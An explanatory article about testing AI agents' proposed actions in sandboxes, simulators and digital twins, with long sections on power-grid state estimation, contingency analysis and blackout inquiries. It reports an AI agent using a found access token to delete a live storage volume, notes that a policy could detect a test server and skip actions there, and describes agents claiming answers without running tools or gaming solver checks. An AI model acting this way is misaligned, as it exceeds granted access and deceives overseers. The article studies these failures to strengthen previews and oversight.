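# Testing AI-generated plans in simulators, sandboxes and digital twins before they are carried out

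## What is a preview of a plan, and what can it tell the person who must approve it?

A preview of a plan, or dry run, tests the plan on a model or copy of the system it would change, before anyone decides whether to carry it out. Grid operators preview the loss of a power line on a computer model of the network. Software engineers try a change in a copy of their service, and roboticists run a controller in a physics simulator before it moves a real arm. Previews are now also used for the plans of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. These agents propose more commands for live systems than any person can review one by one.

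Suppose an online shop asks an agent to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years. The agent writes a deletion command. A second component runs it on a copy of the database and lists what changed. A manager, or a program standing in for one, checks the list and approves or rejects the command. The command runs on the live database only after approval.

This division of labour came into AI safety writing largely through Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts it with the older picture of a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce many competing proposals, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the proposals, separate agents implement the chosen one in bounded steps, and monitoring leads to revisions. Drexler's later *Framework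 for a Hypercapable World* describes the same pattern as the way human institutions already run large projects, with planning teams, decision-makers and operational units. When a plan exists outside the planner, people can inspect it and also run it on a copy of the system it would affect. Drexler discusses evaluation in general and does not specifically call for simulation, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulator a distinct component of an agent, separate from the channel for human approval. As Drexler stresses, the separation concerns roles and not competence, so the planner may be far more capable than the simulator that forecasts the effects of its plans. Whether a weaker simulator can check such a planner is disputed.

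### The steps of a preview

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool, Caper, that previews the shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) that coding agents propose. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which sits in a sealed container with no network connection, then runs the command there and records its requests to the operating system. The raw record typically runs to tens of kilobytes. Caper cuts it down to a report of about four kilobytes that lists the files changed, connections attempted, credentials read and output produced. A separate language model compares the report with what the user asked for. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

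Running a command can reveal effects that reading it would not. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, a standard command for clearing out temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command removes the build folder in one workspace and the source code with its whole history in another.

The shop's deletion has the same property. The command mentions only the customer table, so nobody can tell from it whether invoices will be deleted too. That depends on whether the database has a "cascade" rule, which deletes everything attached to a customer when the customer is deleted. Running the command on a copy of the database shows how many invoices would be lost.

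Caper's report covers what happens while the command runs. Many effects take longer to appear, so a preview usually has to advance the model through time as well. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of AI driving agents in a simulated city, includes a tool, SimAct, that does this. It takes up to four candidate plans and copies the current state into a forecast world containing only information available to the agent, such as typical traffic and incidents already seen. SimAct simulates each plan to the end of the day, reports its lateness, spending and energy margin, and recommends the lowest-cost plan that completes the day. For the shop, this means letting the copy run overnight, when a scheduled job recalculates loyalty points from the customer table and may fail because of the gaps.

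The preview is then compared with limits that someone must already have written down. For example, the plan must not lose invoices that the tax office may ask for or lock the order table for longer than sixty seconds. The approver receives a report that includes the results of this comparison.

### Simulators, emulation, sandboxes and digital twins

SimAct and Caper produce their forecasts differently, which affects what each can reveal. SimAct uses a simulator, a program that computes the effects its developers wrote into it. If they left out flooded roads, no forecast will show a plan running into one. Caper uses emulation, which means it runs the real system's own code, so effects that nobody described can still appear. The terms are not always used this way. The earlier system ToolEmu is a simulator in this sense, although it has a language model "emulate" a tool. As Wu and colleagues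 point out, the result is the model's prediction of what the tool will do, not the output of the tool's code.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where actions can run without touching the live system. Isolation does not guarantee accuracy. A sandbox with an empty database is safe, but it will never show the shop its missing invoices. Isolation can even reduce fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches the real system in the respects that matter for the decision. For example, Caper cuts off the network because restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything that has left the container. Its report can therefore show that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done.

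A digital twin is a model of one particular system. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. The twin must also update itself with data from its physical counterpart, have predictive capability, and inform decisions. The report puts the most emphasis on the two-way flow, in which measurements correct the model and the model's forecasts lead to changes in the system. A simulator of a type of jet engine describes any engine of that type, whereas the twin of one engine takes in data after its flights and tracks that engine's wear.

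The National Academies ask that a digital twin be "fit for purpose", which doesn't require it to be as detailed as possible. They define validation as measuring a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", so a model can only be valid for a particular decision. Verification checks only whether the program correctly solves the equations it contains, so a fully verified program can still contain the wrong equations.

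### Plans and policies

A preview's value also depends on whether it runs a plan or a policy. A plan is a fixed list of actions, such as "delete records 1, 5 and 9". A policy chooses each action in response to what it observes. For example, an agent might search for inactive customers, delete them, look for errors and try again. A plan issues the same actions in the copy and in the live system, so any difference in the outcome must come from a difference between the two systems or their starting states. A policy can choose different actions in the copy, often only because conditions there differ. If the copy has no shoppers, for instance, the agent may never run into the locked record that would have made it look for a workaround. But a policy can also respond to a sign that it is in a copy, such as a server name with "test" in it. Even a deletion script that looks like a fixed list is a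 policy if one line makes it skip the invoices on the test server.

A preview of a plan shows the approver which actions will follow, whereas a preview of a policy shows only one sample of its behaviour. However, a policy can stop when a deletion fails, while a plan continues. For single commands, Caper avoids a difference between the preview and the real run by running each allowed command only once, so that the run under review becomes the real one.

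### How wrong can the model be?

How far a copy departs from the real system and how much the departure matters are separate quantities. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap. For the part that concerns how the system changes from one moment to the next, they write

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

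Here $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $D$ is some measure of how much two such sets of probabilities differ. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment, $\mathcal{M}_r$. A second term of the same form compares what the sensors would report in the two environments. The performance gap concerns one policy, $\pi$:

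$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

$J$ is the total reward the policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. The formula also applies to a plan, which is a policy whose actions don't depend on what it observes.

Both quantities are averages, so relying on them to judge safety is risky. If a model matches reality in 999 states out of a thousand but is badly wrong in the last one, $G_{\text{dyn}}$ may be small even when the plan leads to that state.

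Neither gap settles whether the verdict is right, because the size of an error matters only in relation to the distance from the limit. Suppose the shop allows the order table to be locked for at most 60 seconds. If the preview forecasts 10 seconds and the real deletion takes 30, the model is off by a factor of three but the verdict is still correct. If the preview forecasts 58 seconds and the real deletion takes 62, the model is off by only about six per cent, but the shop has approved a deletion that breaks its limit. Errors can also cancel. A model that underestimates both the number of records and the speed of the disk may predict the right time, but its forecasts can become wrong when the disk is replaced. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that exact replication is not achievable in practice, and is not necessary if the policy tolerates the differences. In robotics, a physically less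 accurate model has sometimes produced the better controller.

### Wrong verdicts and where they come from

A preview can pass a harmful plan as safe, which is a missed harm, or reject a safe plan, which is a false alarm. Wu and colleagues built a test for both errors, with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a protected file, and 102 matching tasks in which the same command runs a harmless tool. With the Caper system, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

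Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate sounds low. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a simpler safeguard, a program that checks shell commands without running them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. If one command in a hundred is invalid, then out of 10,000 commands the check catches about 96 of the 100 invalid ones and also flags 990 valid ones, so roughly ten flags in eleven are false. An approver who sees that ratio every day has good reason to start approving flagged commands without checking them, which would let harmful ones through.

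A pass is a claim that the outcome will stay within set limits if the live system starts in the state the preview assumed and changes as the model does. The claim can be wrong because of errors in the starting state, the model or the checks applied to the outcome. Even when the result is sound, people can fail to make good use of it.

A preview's starting state is out of date if the live system has changed since it was copied, as when one of the shop's dormant customers places an order ten minutes after the preview. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied such changes across sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. When they forced a change between the check and the action, checking first led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. Because the bad timing was deliberate, this figure does not measure how often such collisions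 happen. Guards that refused to act whenever anything had changed blocked 80% to 100% of the cases in which the change was harmless. A better guard rechecked only the facts that made the action safe, just as the write was made. It blocked none of the harmless cases and recorded no unsafe writes under the conditions it covered.

A preview can be wrong if the simulator's model of the system is wrong. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) describes an incident at Railway, a hosting company. A customer's AI agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live storage volume through Railway's programming interface. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion made through the interface took effect at once and cascaded, so the backups also appeared to be gone. Railway recovered the data and has since added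 the 48-hour delay to the interface. The interface ran the request without a preview, but a simulator built from the dashboard's behaviour would have wrongly shown the deletion as reversible.

Sometimes the preview shows the harm correctly, but no check tests for it. If the shop tests only for error messages and locked tables, the deletion passes even though the invoices are missing from the copy. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards outside the written conditions of their better guard, and all five got through. To address this problem, Caper instructs the approving model to look for effects that a command sets up for later, and not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof of safety.

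A person who reads a preview may still approve a dangerous plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and met one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. People guarding their own data with a good report in hand may do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and saw only the command, not a forecast of its effects. Anthropic also published the figures in support of its automated alternative. Users of the same product reject 39% of whole plans but 3% of single requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because a plan offers more to disagree with. Replacing the human reader with an AI agent does not remove the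 difficulty. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do not reliably act on correct forecasts.

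## How do grid operators and industrial plants test an action before taking it?

Power grid operators have no spare network on which to test a switching operation, so for decades they have tested it on a computer model first. Their software estimates the grid's current state, then computes how it would change after a failure or an action the operator is considering. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission operators, and the coordinators who oversee them, to make such an assessment every 30 minutes. ReliabilityFirst (2023) defines the assessment as covering existing conditions and those that would follow a "contingency", meaning the sudden loss of a component.

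### Estimating the present state of the grid

A control room receives a stream of noisy readings from meters across the network. Some readings arrive late, and some lines have no meter. State estimation uses these readings to compute the most likely condition of the grid, which NERC (2017) describes as the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect, and the angle measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus.

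Magnitudes and angles are enough because the laws of electricity fix everything else. In the notation of Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the power entering the network at bus $i$ is

$$P_i = V_i \sum_{j} V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right)$$

where $V$ is voltage, $\theta$ is angle, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. On high-voltage lines resistance is small and voltages stay near their nominal value, so for hand calculation the flow from $i$ to $j$ is roughly $(\theta_i-\theta_j)/x_{ij}$. The reactance $x_{ij}$ measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current.

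The software first reads the recorded position of every breaker (the switches that connect and disconnect equipment) and builds a map of which lines are in service. It then starts from a guess at the state, $x$, and computes what each meter ought to read if the guess were right. The difference between the actual reading $z_i$ and the computed reading $h_i(x)$ is the residual. The best estimate is the state that minimizes

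$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of meter $i$'s error. Dividing by the variance gives accurate meters more weight, and the method's name is weighted least squares. The equations are nonlinear, so the software improves its guess in repeated steps until the answer stops moving.

A grid of three buses, A, B and C, illustrates the calculation. Lines AB, BC and AC join them, all with the same reactance. The angle difference from A to C equals the difference from A to B plus the difference from B to C, so the flow on AC must equal the sum of the flows on AB and BC. Suppose the meters read 63 MW on AC and 30 MW on each of the others, a discrepancy of 3 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and estimates the flows on AC, AB and BC as 62, 31 and 31 MW. If the AC meter has a standard deviation of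 1 MW and the others 2 MW, least squares adjusts the AC reading less than the others, and the estimates are about 62.7, 31.3 and 31.3 MW.

Large residuals point to bad data. With ordinary noise, $J$ should be close to the number of spare measurements, which is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The example has three readings and two unknown angles, so it has one spare measurement, and noise alone would push $J$ above about 6.6 only once in a hundred times. The usual response to a high $J$ is to discard the reading whose residual is largest relative to its expected size and solve again. Identifying the faulty meter this way takes more than one spare measurement, because with only one, all three scaled residuals are equal.

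### Contingency analysis and the N-1 rule

Contingency analysis starts from the grid's estimated state and simulates the loss of each important component in turn. A grid that would stay within its limits after losing any single component has N-1 security.

Suppose a power station at A supplies 120 MW to a city at C through a direct line, AC, and a path through B. Each line can carry 100 MW. The path through B has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 40 MW compared with 80 MW on AC. Every line is within its limit, but the grid is insecure because if AC failed, all 120 MW would move to the path through B and overload it. The operator considers starting a 30 MW generator at C, which would cut the supply from A to 90 MW, and previews that change before ordering it.

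| Component lost | A supplies 120 MW | A supplies 90 MW, C generates 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | AC 80, A-B-C 40 | AC 60, A-B-C 30 |
| Line AC | A-B-C 120, overloaded | A-B-C 90 |
| Line AB or BC | AC 120, overloaded | AC 90 |
| Generator at C | none running | AC 80, A-B-C 40 |

The second plan passes, provided the station at A can make up the 30 MW if the local generator fails. After that failure the grid would be back in its original, insecure state. N-1 security therefore covers one loss at a time, and operators have to restore it after each loss, before another occurs.

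Disconnecting 20 MW of customers at C would also pass the check, since A would then supply 100 MW, which the surviving path could only just carry. The check doesn't assess whether cutting off customers is acceptable, so that needs a separate criterion, such as a rule that ranks load cuts last.

Operators check planned work the same way. If a crew wants to open BC for maintenance while the local generator runs, the preview shows AC carrying 90 MW, which is within its limit. It also shows that losing AC would then cut the city off from A and leave 30 MW of generation to serve 120 MW of demand. The operator would refuse the request or find more supply at C before approving it.

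### When the recorded breaker position is wrong

Suppose that BC is already open, but its status signal has failed and the model still shows it as closed. AC is actually carrying 90 MW, but the contingency program calculates 60 MW on AC and 30 MW on A-B-C. It predicts that if AC fails, the path through B will carry 90 MW, so it classifies the state as secure. These calculations would be correct if BC were closed. Because BC is open, there is no path through B, and losing AC would black out most or all of the city.

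Whether state estimation exposes the error depends on where the meters are. With a working meter on each line, the readings are 90, 0 and 0 MW, but according to the map, the first should equal the sum of the other two. Least squares estimates the flows as 60, 30 and 30 MW, which leaves a residual of 30 MW on every meter. If each meter has a standard deviation of 2 MW, $J$ is 675, far above the alarm threshold of 6.6. However, a routine that assumes the map is correct will look for a faulty meter even though all three are accurate, and its "corrected" flows will be exactly those of the healthy network.

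If the only meters are at the buses, there is no alarm. They show 90 MW entering at A, nothing at B and a net 90 MW leaving at C. A network with BC closed fits these readings exactly, so every residual is zero. A small residual is evidence that the model agrees with the available measurements, but a wrong model can also agree with them when they are sparse.

Some estimators therefore treat a suspicious breaker position as another unknown to solve for. Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, propose comparing measurements with the physics of the local substation, with neighbouring substations and with predicted flows to detect where the recorded network differs from the real one. Control rooms also need a way to work when the data or tools fail completely. Staff of the US energy regulator FERC, NERC and its regional bodies reviewed how nine coordinators and transmission operators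 assess their grids in that situation and issued recommendations.

### Steady-state and dynamic studies

The flows in the three-bus table are steady-state results. They describe the grid after the disturbance has died away, on the assumption that it does. A dynamic study tests that assumption by simulating the seconds in between. In the secure plan, losing AC raises the flow through B from 30 to 90 MW. The angle between A and C must then triple, because before the failure it drives 60 MW over one line's reactance and afterwards it drives 90 MW over two. The heavy rotors of the generators have to swing to their new positions, and they can overshoot. A simple model of one rotor is

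$$M\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} = P_{\text{mech}} - P_{\text{elec}}$$

where $\delta$ is the rotor's angle, $M$ its inertia, and the right-hand side is the power from the turbine minus the power delivered to the grid. During a short circuit the grid takes less power while the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor accelerates. If it gets too far ahead before the fault clears, the generator falls out of step and disconnects. The steady-state study of the same event can still show every line within its limit.

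*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a tool that assesses whether a new power plant or large load may connect to a grid, and gives pass criteria for both kinds of study. In normal operation, voltages must stay within 5% of nominal and lines within their ratings. After the loss of a component, voltages may be up to 10% above or below nominal and lines may carry up to 110% of their normal rating, since equipment can tolerate a short overload. The dynamic study simulates a short circuit of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and follows the generators for ten seconds to see whether they stay in step.

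The final stage screens for electromagnetic transients, very fast effects that matter for solar farms and batteries, which connect through power electronics. The tool checks that the grid's short-circuit strength at the connection point is at least three times the size of the new plant, but does not simulate the waveforms. This is a reasonable screen, but an approver who reads "electromagnetic transient screening: passed" could easily mistake it for a full simulation. The last two stages are optional and apply only to equipment with power electronics, so an approval for a data centre rests on steady-state studies alone.

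### Model predictive control: preview, act, measure, repeat

Refineries and chemical plants put previews inside the controller itself. In model predictive control, a computer simulates many possible sequences of actions over a coming period, say the next hour, and picks the one with the lowest cost that respects the plant's limits:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

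Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $\ell$ the cost and $f$ the model. The controller carries out only the first action, $u_0$, then measures the plant again, discards the rest of the sequence and solves the problem again from the new state. Making a new plan at every step in this way amounts to a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each measured state.

In a simple example, a well-insulated tank must be heated from 60°C to 80°C. The model assumes that each unit of steam raises the temperature by 2°C, but the real pipes are fouled and the true figure is 1.5°C. The valve admits at most five units a minute. A fixed plan of five units a minute for two minutes would end at 75°C. Model predictive control instead recalculates the plan each minute from the measured temperature. After the first minute, the tank is at 67.5°C rather than the forecast 70°C, so the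 next calculation starts from 67.5°C. The tank then reaches 75°C, 78.75°C and 79.7°C over the next three minutes, converging on the target even though the model still overestimates the effect of steam by a third.

Feedback alone does not correct every model error. Once the valve is no longer at its limit, each step multiplies the remaining error by one minus the ratio of the real effect to the modelled effect. In the tank, that factor is 0.25. If the real effect were more than twice the modelled one, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. If it had the opposite sign, every correction would increase the error. A constant disturbance that the model omits, such as a heat leak, leaves a lasting error unless the controller also estimates the disturbance from its past forecasting errors.

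None of this helps when the first action cannot be undone. For example, a controller may have to add a reagent to a batch that spoils above 90°C. If the model forecasts a peak of 85°C and the real peak is 95°C, the plant learns the full error only after the batch has spoiled. A longer simulation with the same model would not have prevented this. The plant needs either a margin larger than the model's likely error, here more than ten degrees, or a smaller first dose that reveals the error while the batch can still be rescued. The second option requires an action that can be divided, which rules out firing an explosive bolt or making a public announcement.

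### Replicas and twins of one particular plant

Nuclear power station crews train on full-scope simulators. Each simulator reproduces the control room of one plant, panel by panel, and connects it to a computer model of the reactor, cooling systems, turbines and electrical supply. When a trainee closes a valve, the simulated pressures and alarms change as they would in the plant. In the United States, candidates for a reactor operator's licence take part of their test on a simulator. Utilities also use simulators to try new procedures and control system changes before using them in the real control room.

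Such a session previews a policy, so a successful run shows only that one crew coped with one version of an accident on one day. This is why operators return for requalification. The physical model also has limits, and the American standard for these simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5, calls for a way to alert the instructor when a scenario exceeds them. Few other simulators provide such an explicit warning. For power grids, engineers can also connect real controllers and protection devices to a simulated network, which is a step between simulation and full live operation.

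Unlike a training simulator, a digital twin must track the plant's condition from hour to hour. Another version of *Digital Twin + AI*, by Choi, Jain and Zhang, demonstrates a grid twin from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), where two of the three worked. The twin takes the contingencies flagged by the operator's live analysis and tries to reproduce each one in a second simulator. It sorts them by whether they cause no issue, a controlled loss, or an uncontrolled loss of load and generation. If a line would overload, the twin looks for a new way to divide output among the generators, simulates the result and sends the operator a recommendation.

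The twin also re-examines contingencies that the live software failed to solve. Such a failure is hard to interpret because it may be only a numerical problem, or it may mean that no stable operating state exists after the contingency, as in a voltage collapse. Solving the case with a second program helps distinguish the two, although any error in the network data that both programs share will affect both results. The slides show how data moves through the demonstration but don't report how often its recommendations were right.

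### AI agents whose proposals go through an engineering solver

Language models are poor substitutes for the programs that compute power flows. Rojas and colleagues gave three recent models the data for standard test grids and asked them to calculate the flows directly. The average error per line was 2 to 5 MW on a 14-bus grid and 54 to 99 MW on a 118-bus grid. When the same models called a conventional solver, the errors nearly disappeared. A model can also skip the solver without any indication that it has done so. Shamseldein reports that when DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the largest load that one bus could accept, it answered about 127 MW without running the capacity tool, while the verified limit was 3.9 MW.

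Developers therefore tend to let the language model interpret requests and propose actions while a solver computes the consequences. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) uses this approach to schedule generators and rank vulnerable lines. Shamseldein's Grid-Mind is a separate system. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), one agent plans repairs to an overloaded grid, a second executes them on a sandboxed copy, and a third approves the outcome or rolls it back. GridDebugAgent (Rojas and colleagues) diagnoses a failed grid, acts on the grid model, reruns the solver and tries again. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from NREL, describes an assistant for control-room operators.

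| System | Task | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind (Jin and colleagues) | Cheapest safe generator schedule; most critical lines | IEEE test grids of up to 300 buses | All schedules solved on the 118-bus grid; five of six models chose the same critical lines |
| Grid-Agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Remove overloads, bad voltages and disconnections | IEEE 30-bus and 69-bus, CIGRE medium-voltage | 100% success with four models; 63% and 44% with two small ones |
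| Grid-Mind (Shamseldein) | Assess new connections | IEEE 118-bus | Right tool chosen in 84% of 50 requests |
| GridDebugAgent (Rojas and colleagues) | Repair a grid after failures | IEEE 14-, 30- and 57-bus | 17 of 39 cases repaired; violations cut from 497 to 237 |
| eGridGPT (Choi and colleagues) | Advise operators | Operating and planning models, offline | Matched equipment names in minutes rather than weeks |

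None of these results comes from a live grid. The first four systems ran only on standard benchmark grids, which researchers use because everyone has the same data. Argonne National Laboratory, where GridMind originated, also describes its tests as experiments on standard power grid models. Such grids have at most a few hundred buses, and Zhang and colleagues leave networks with thousands to future work. The benchmark files also contain no stuck breaker signals or missing meters, so the agents start with a perfect state estimate, which no control room has.

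The percentages measure different things. Grid-Mind's 84% is the share of requests for which the agent chose the right study or correctly chose none. Most of its errors on fully specified requests were asking for unneeded clarification, which is irritating but safe. GridDebugAgent's 17 repairs passed a harder test, because Rojas and colleagues reran the solver on the final network and ignored the agent's own account of its success. Its repair rate fell from 62% on the smallest grid to 23% on the largest. The same language model without a solver repaired only 3 of the 39 cases, but it had only one attempt at each, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the simulator and how much from repeated attempts. The model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and a newer one would probably do better.

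A longer-lasting concern is which checks a grid must pass to count as "repaired." Grid-Agent checks for voltages and flows outside their limits and for disconnected buses. It does not check N-1 security, so the opening state of the three-bus example, with 80 MW on one path and 40 on the other, would count as healthy. Its agents may also place a battery at any bus they choose. The battery is available immediately in the simulator, but a real utility would need months to install one unless it had mobile units standing by. GridDebugAgent can cut customers' load, and its main score counts the remaining violations but not the customers cut off to remove them. An agent that retries until the solver reports no violations has many chances to find solutions like these.

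Connecting an agent to a solver doesn't guarantee that the answer makes physical sense either. In a sample run from Jin and colleagues, GridMind reported a solution to the 118-bus case with 4,242 MW of demand and 3,868 MW of generation. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so about 374 MW is unaccounted for. The log shows the case as solved, with a score of 7.2 out of 10, but the agent pointed out the imbalance to the user, suggested that it was a reporting mismatch and advised checking it.

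In another test, GPT-5 Mini listed a different set of five critical lines and gave a worst overload of 165%, while the five other models gave 137%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stresses the others missed. But the disagreement arises from using a language model for work that ordinary arithmetic does reliably. A complete N-1 study of this grid takes only 186 solver runs, one for each line and transformer, and a short script could sort the results.

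eGridGPT has the most complete preview on paper. In the design of Choi and colleagues, the language model drafts suggestions from live grid data and a digital twin simulates them. The operator can add complications such as a communications failure, and a filter removes suggestions that would cause serious disruption before the operator decides. The 2024 report tests only a preliminary step, matching the names of equipment in the operating model to those in the planning model. That step is dull but important, since a wrong match gives the twin the wrong network. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, presents a working tool for analysing floods of alarms, and still lists the fully automated link between eGridGPT and a digital twin as the next step.

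AI agents already work for a grid operator in California, in a more modest role. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes agents in daily use at the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of lines and generators send it hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service, each of them a plan like the maintenance on BC. Every night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. They run modelling and market checks, compare the requests with past outages, and flag anomalies, but human reviewers make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the software, and gives figures for the time saved but none for dangerous requests that the agents failed to flag. When audience members at an industry panel asked how to test for such misses,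 the panellists recommended benchmarking against classical methods and keeping people in the loop.

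## When has a grid model said safe and the grid then failed?

Large blackouts are among the best-documented cases of harm that advance testing missed, because they lead to public inquiries, which can compare what the control room's software showed with recordings of what the grid did. Inquiries found faults in the data fed to the model in Ohio in 2003, in the model itself in Brazil in 2023, and in the range of dangers that the studies covered in Spain in 2025.

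### Missing data: North America, 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and some 61,800 MW of demand was not met. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the collapse to northern Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability there, and for most of that afternoon its state estimator and contingency analysis gave no valid results.

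At about 12:15, the estimator's solution stopped matching the meter readings, and the large residuals correctly signalled an error. The model still showed an Indiana line in use when it was out of service, because nobody had linked the line's status signal to the estimator. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and obtained a valid contingency analysis at 13:07. The analyst then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on.

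A colleague noticed at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped (disconnected automatically). The model also showed that line as in service, so the estimator failed again. MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had stopped working at 14:14 without its operators realising. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load.

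No tool wrongly showed the grid as secure that afternoon. The last valid analysis was hours old, and a screen without new warnings can look the same whether the grid is healthy or the software has stopped. The task force's simulations suggest that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron shortly before 16:05 could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.5% of the demand eventually lost, but the operators had no working tool to show them that such a drastic step was necessary.

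NERC's reliability rules were voluntary until Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards enforceable. That law is the basis for the assessments that operators must now carry out every half hour. This deadline directly addresses MISO's problem, because a missed assessment is now a violation that someone has to notice.

### A wrong model: Brazil, 2023

At 8:30 on 15 August 2023, a protection device opened a 500 kV line in north-eastern Brazil, although the line had no fault. According to the Tribunal de Contas da União, the federal audit court, the national operator ONS plans its grid to withstand the loss of any one component (N-1 security), and of two in the most important places. The line's flow was within the established limits, but voltage in the region still collapsed. About half a second after the line opened, protection began to separate the north from the north-east,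 and the grid broke into four islands. The country lost 23,368 MW, or 35% of its demand, and full restoration took more than six hours.

The studies were wrong about reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that swings back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Wind and solar plants connect through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how much reactive power they inject when voltage drops. Plant owners had given ONS models in which their plants provided far more voltage support than the real plants did.

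The established limits came from studies that used the faulty models, so staying within them offered no separate protection. When ONS changed the models to match how the plants had behaved, it had to cut the north-east's maximum export from 13,000 to 8,000 MW.

The original models could not reproduce the blackout even after the fact. *Dynamic Changes in the Models of Wind and Photovoltaic Power Plants*, by Catão, Machado and Pires, explains that the simulated grid recovered from the loss of the line, while the real one collapsed. ONS then compared the models with field recordings and corrected them. Some models injected more current during a fault than the equipment could deliver, so ONS capped it. Others responded instantly, so ONS added the delay that real inverters have. In the models, it also set the plants' central controllers to hold reactive power constant instead of adjusting it to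 support the voltage. *Dynamic Analysis of the August 15th, 2023 Partial Blackout*, by ONS engineers Pestana, Torres and colleagues (2026), reports that the simulation followed the observed collapse more closely once the models were adjusted to the recordings.

This is good evidence that the old models were wrong, but it does less to show that the new ones are right, because engineers who already know what happened can often find several sets of corrections that reproduce it. A better test would be a later disturbance that nobody had used to adjust the models.

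ONS needed better data for that, so it asked wind and solar companies to install disturbance recorders and fast synchronised meters, and to submit models checked after commissioning. The audit court found that the companies had completed 36 of 40 actions on recorders but only 5 of 108 on everything else, although some deadlines had not yet passed. ONS was still relying on estimates of how these plants behave. The electricity regulator fined ONS about 15 million reais, partly for failing to validate the models it received. For over a year, uncertainty about the models limited how much power the region could sell. Export capacity returned to 13,000 MW in October 2024, but the auditors attribute the full recovery to new transmission lines.

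### Wrong models across a whole fleet

North America's solar, wind and battery plants have the same weakness. NERC (2025) examined ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. None grew into a blackout like Brazil's. But NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports that planning studies predicted none of these major events, and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them afterwards.

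One reason is that the settings in the models often differ from those in the plants. NERC compared the grid-wide model with owners' accounts of 150 plants, including the settings that make a plant change its output when the grid's frequency drifts from 60 Hz. The two agreed in 87% of cases on whether this response was switched on, but in only 30% on how strongly the plant cuts output when frequency is high, and in 35% on how far frequency must fall before the plant reacts. Some of the errors may be in the owners' answers, since many owners did not have their settings to hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants for them. The comparison shows that planners cannot assume the model matches the plant that was built, though it doesn't show that these particular settings caused the ten disturbances.

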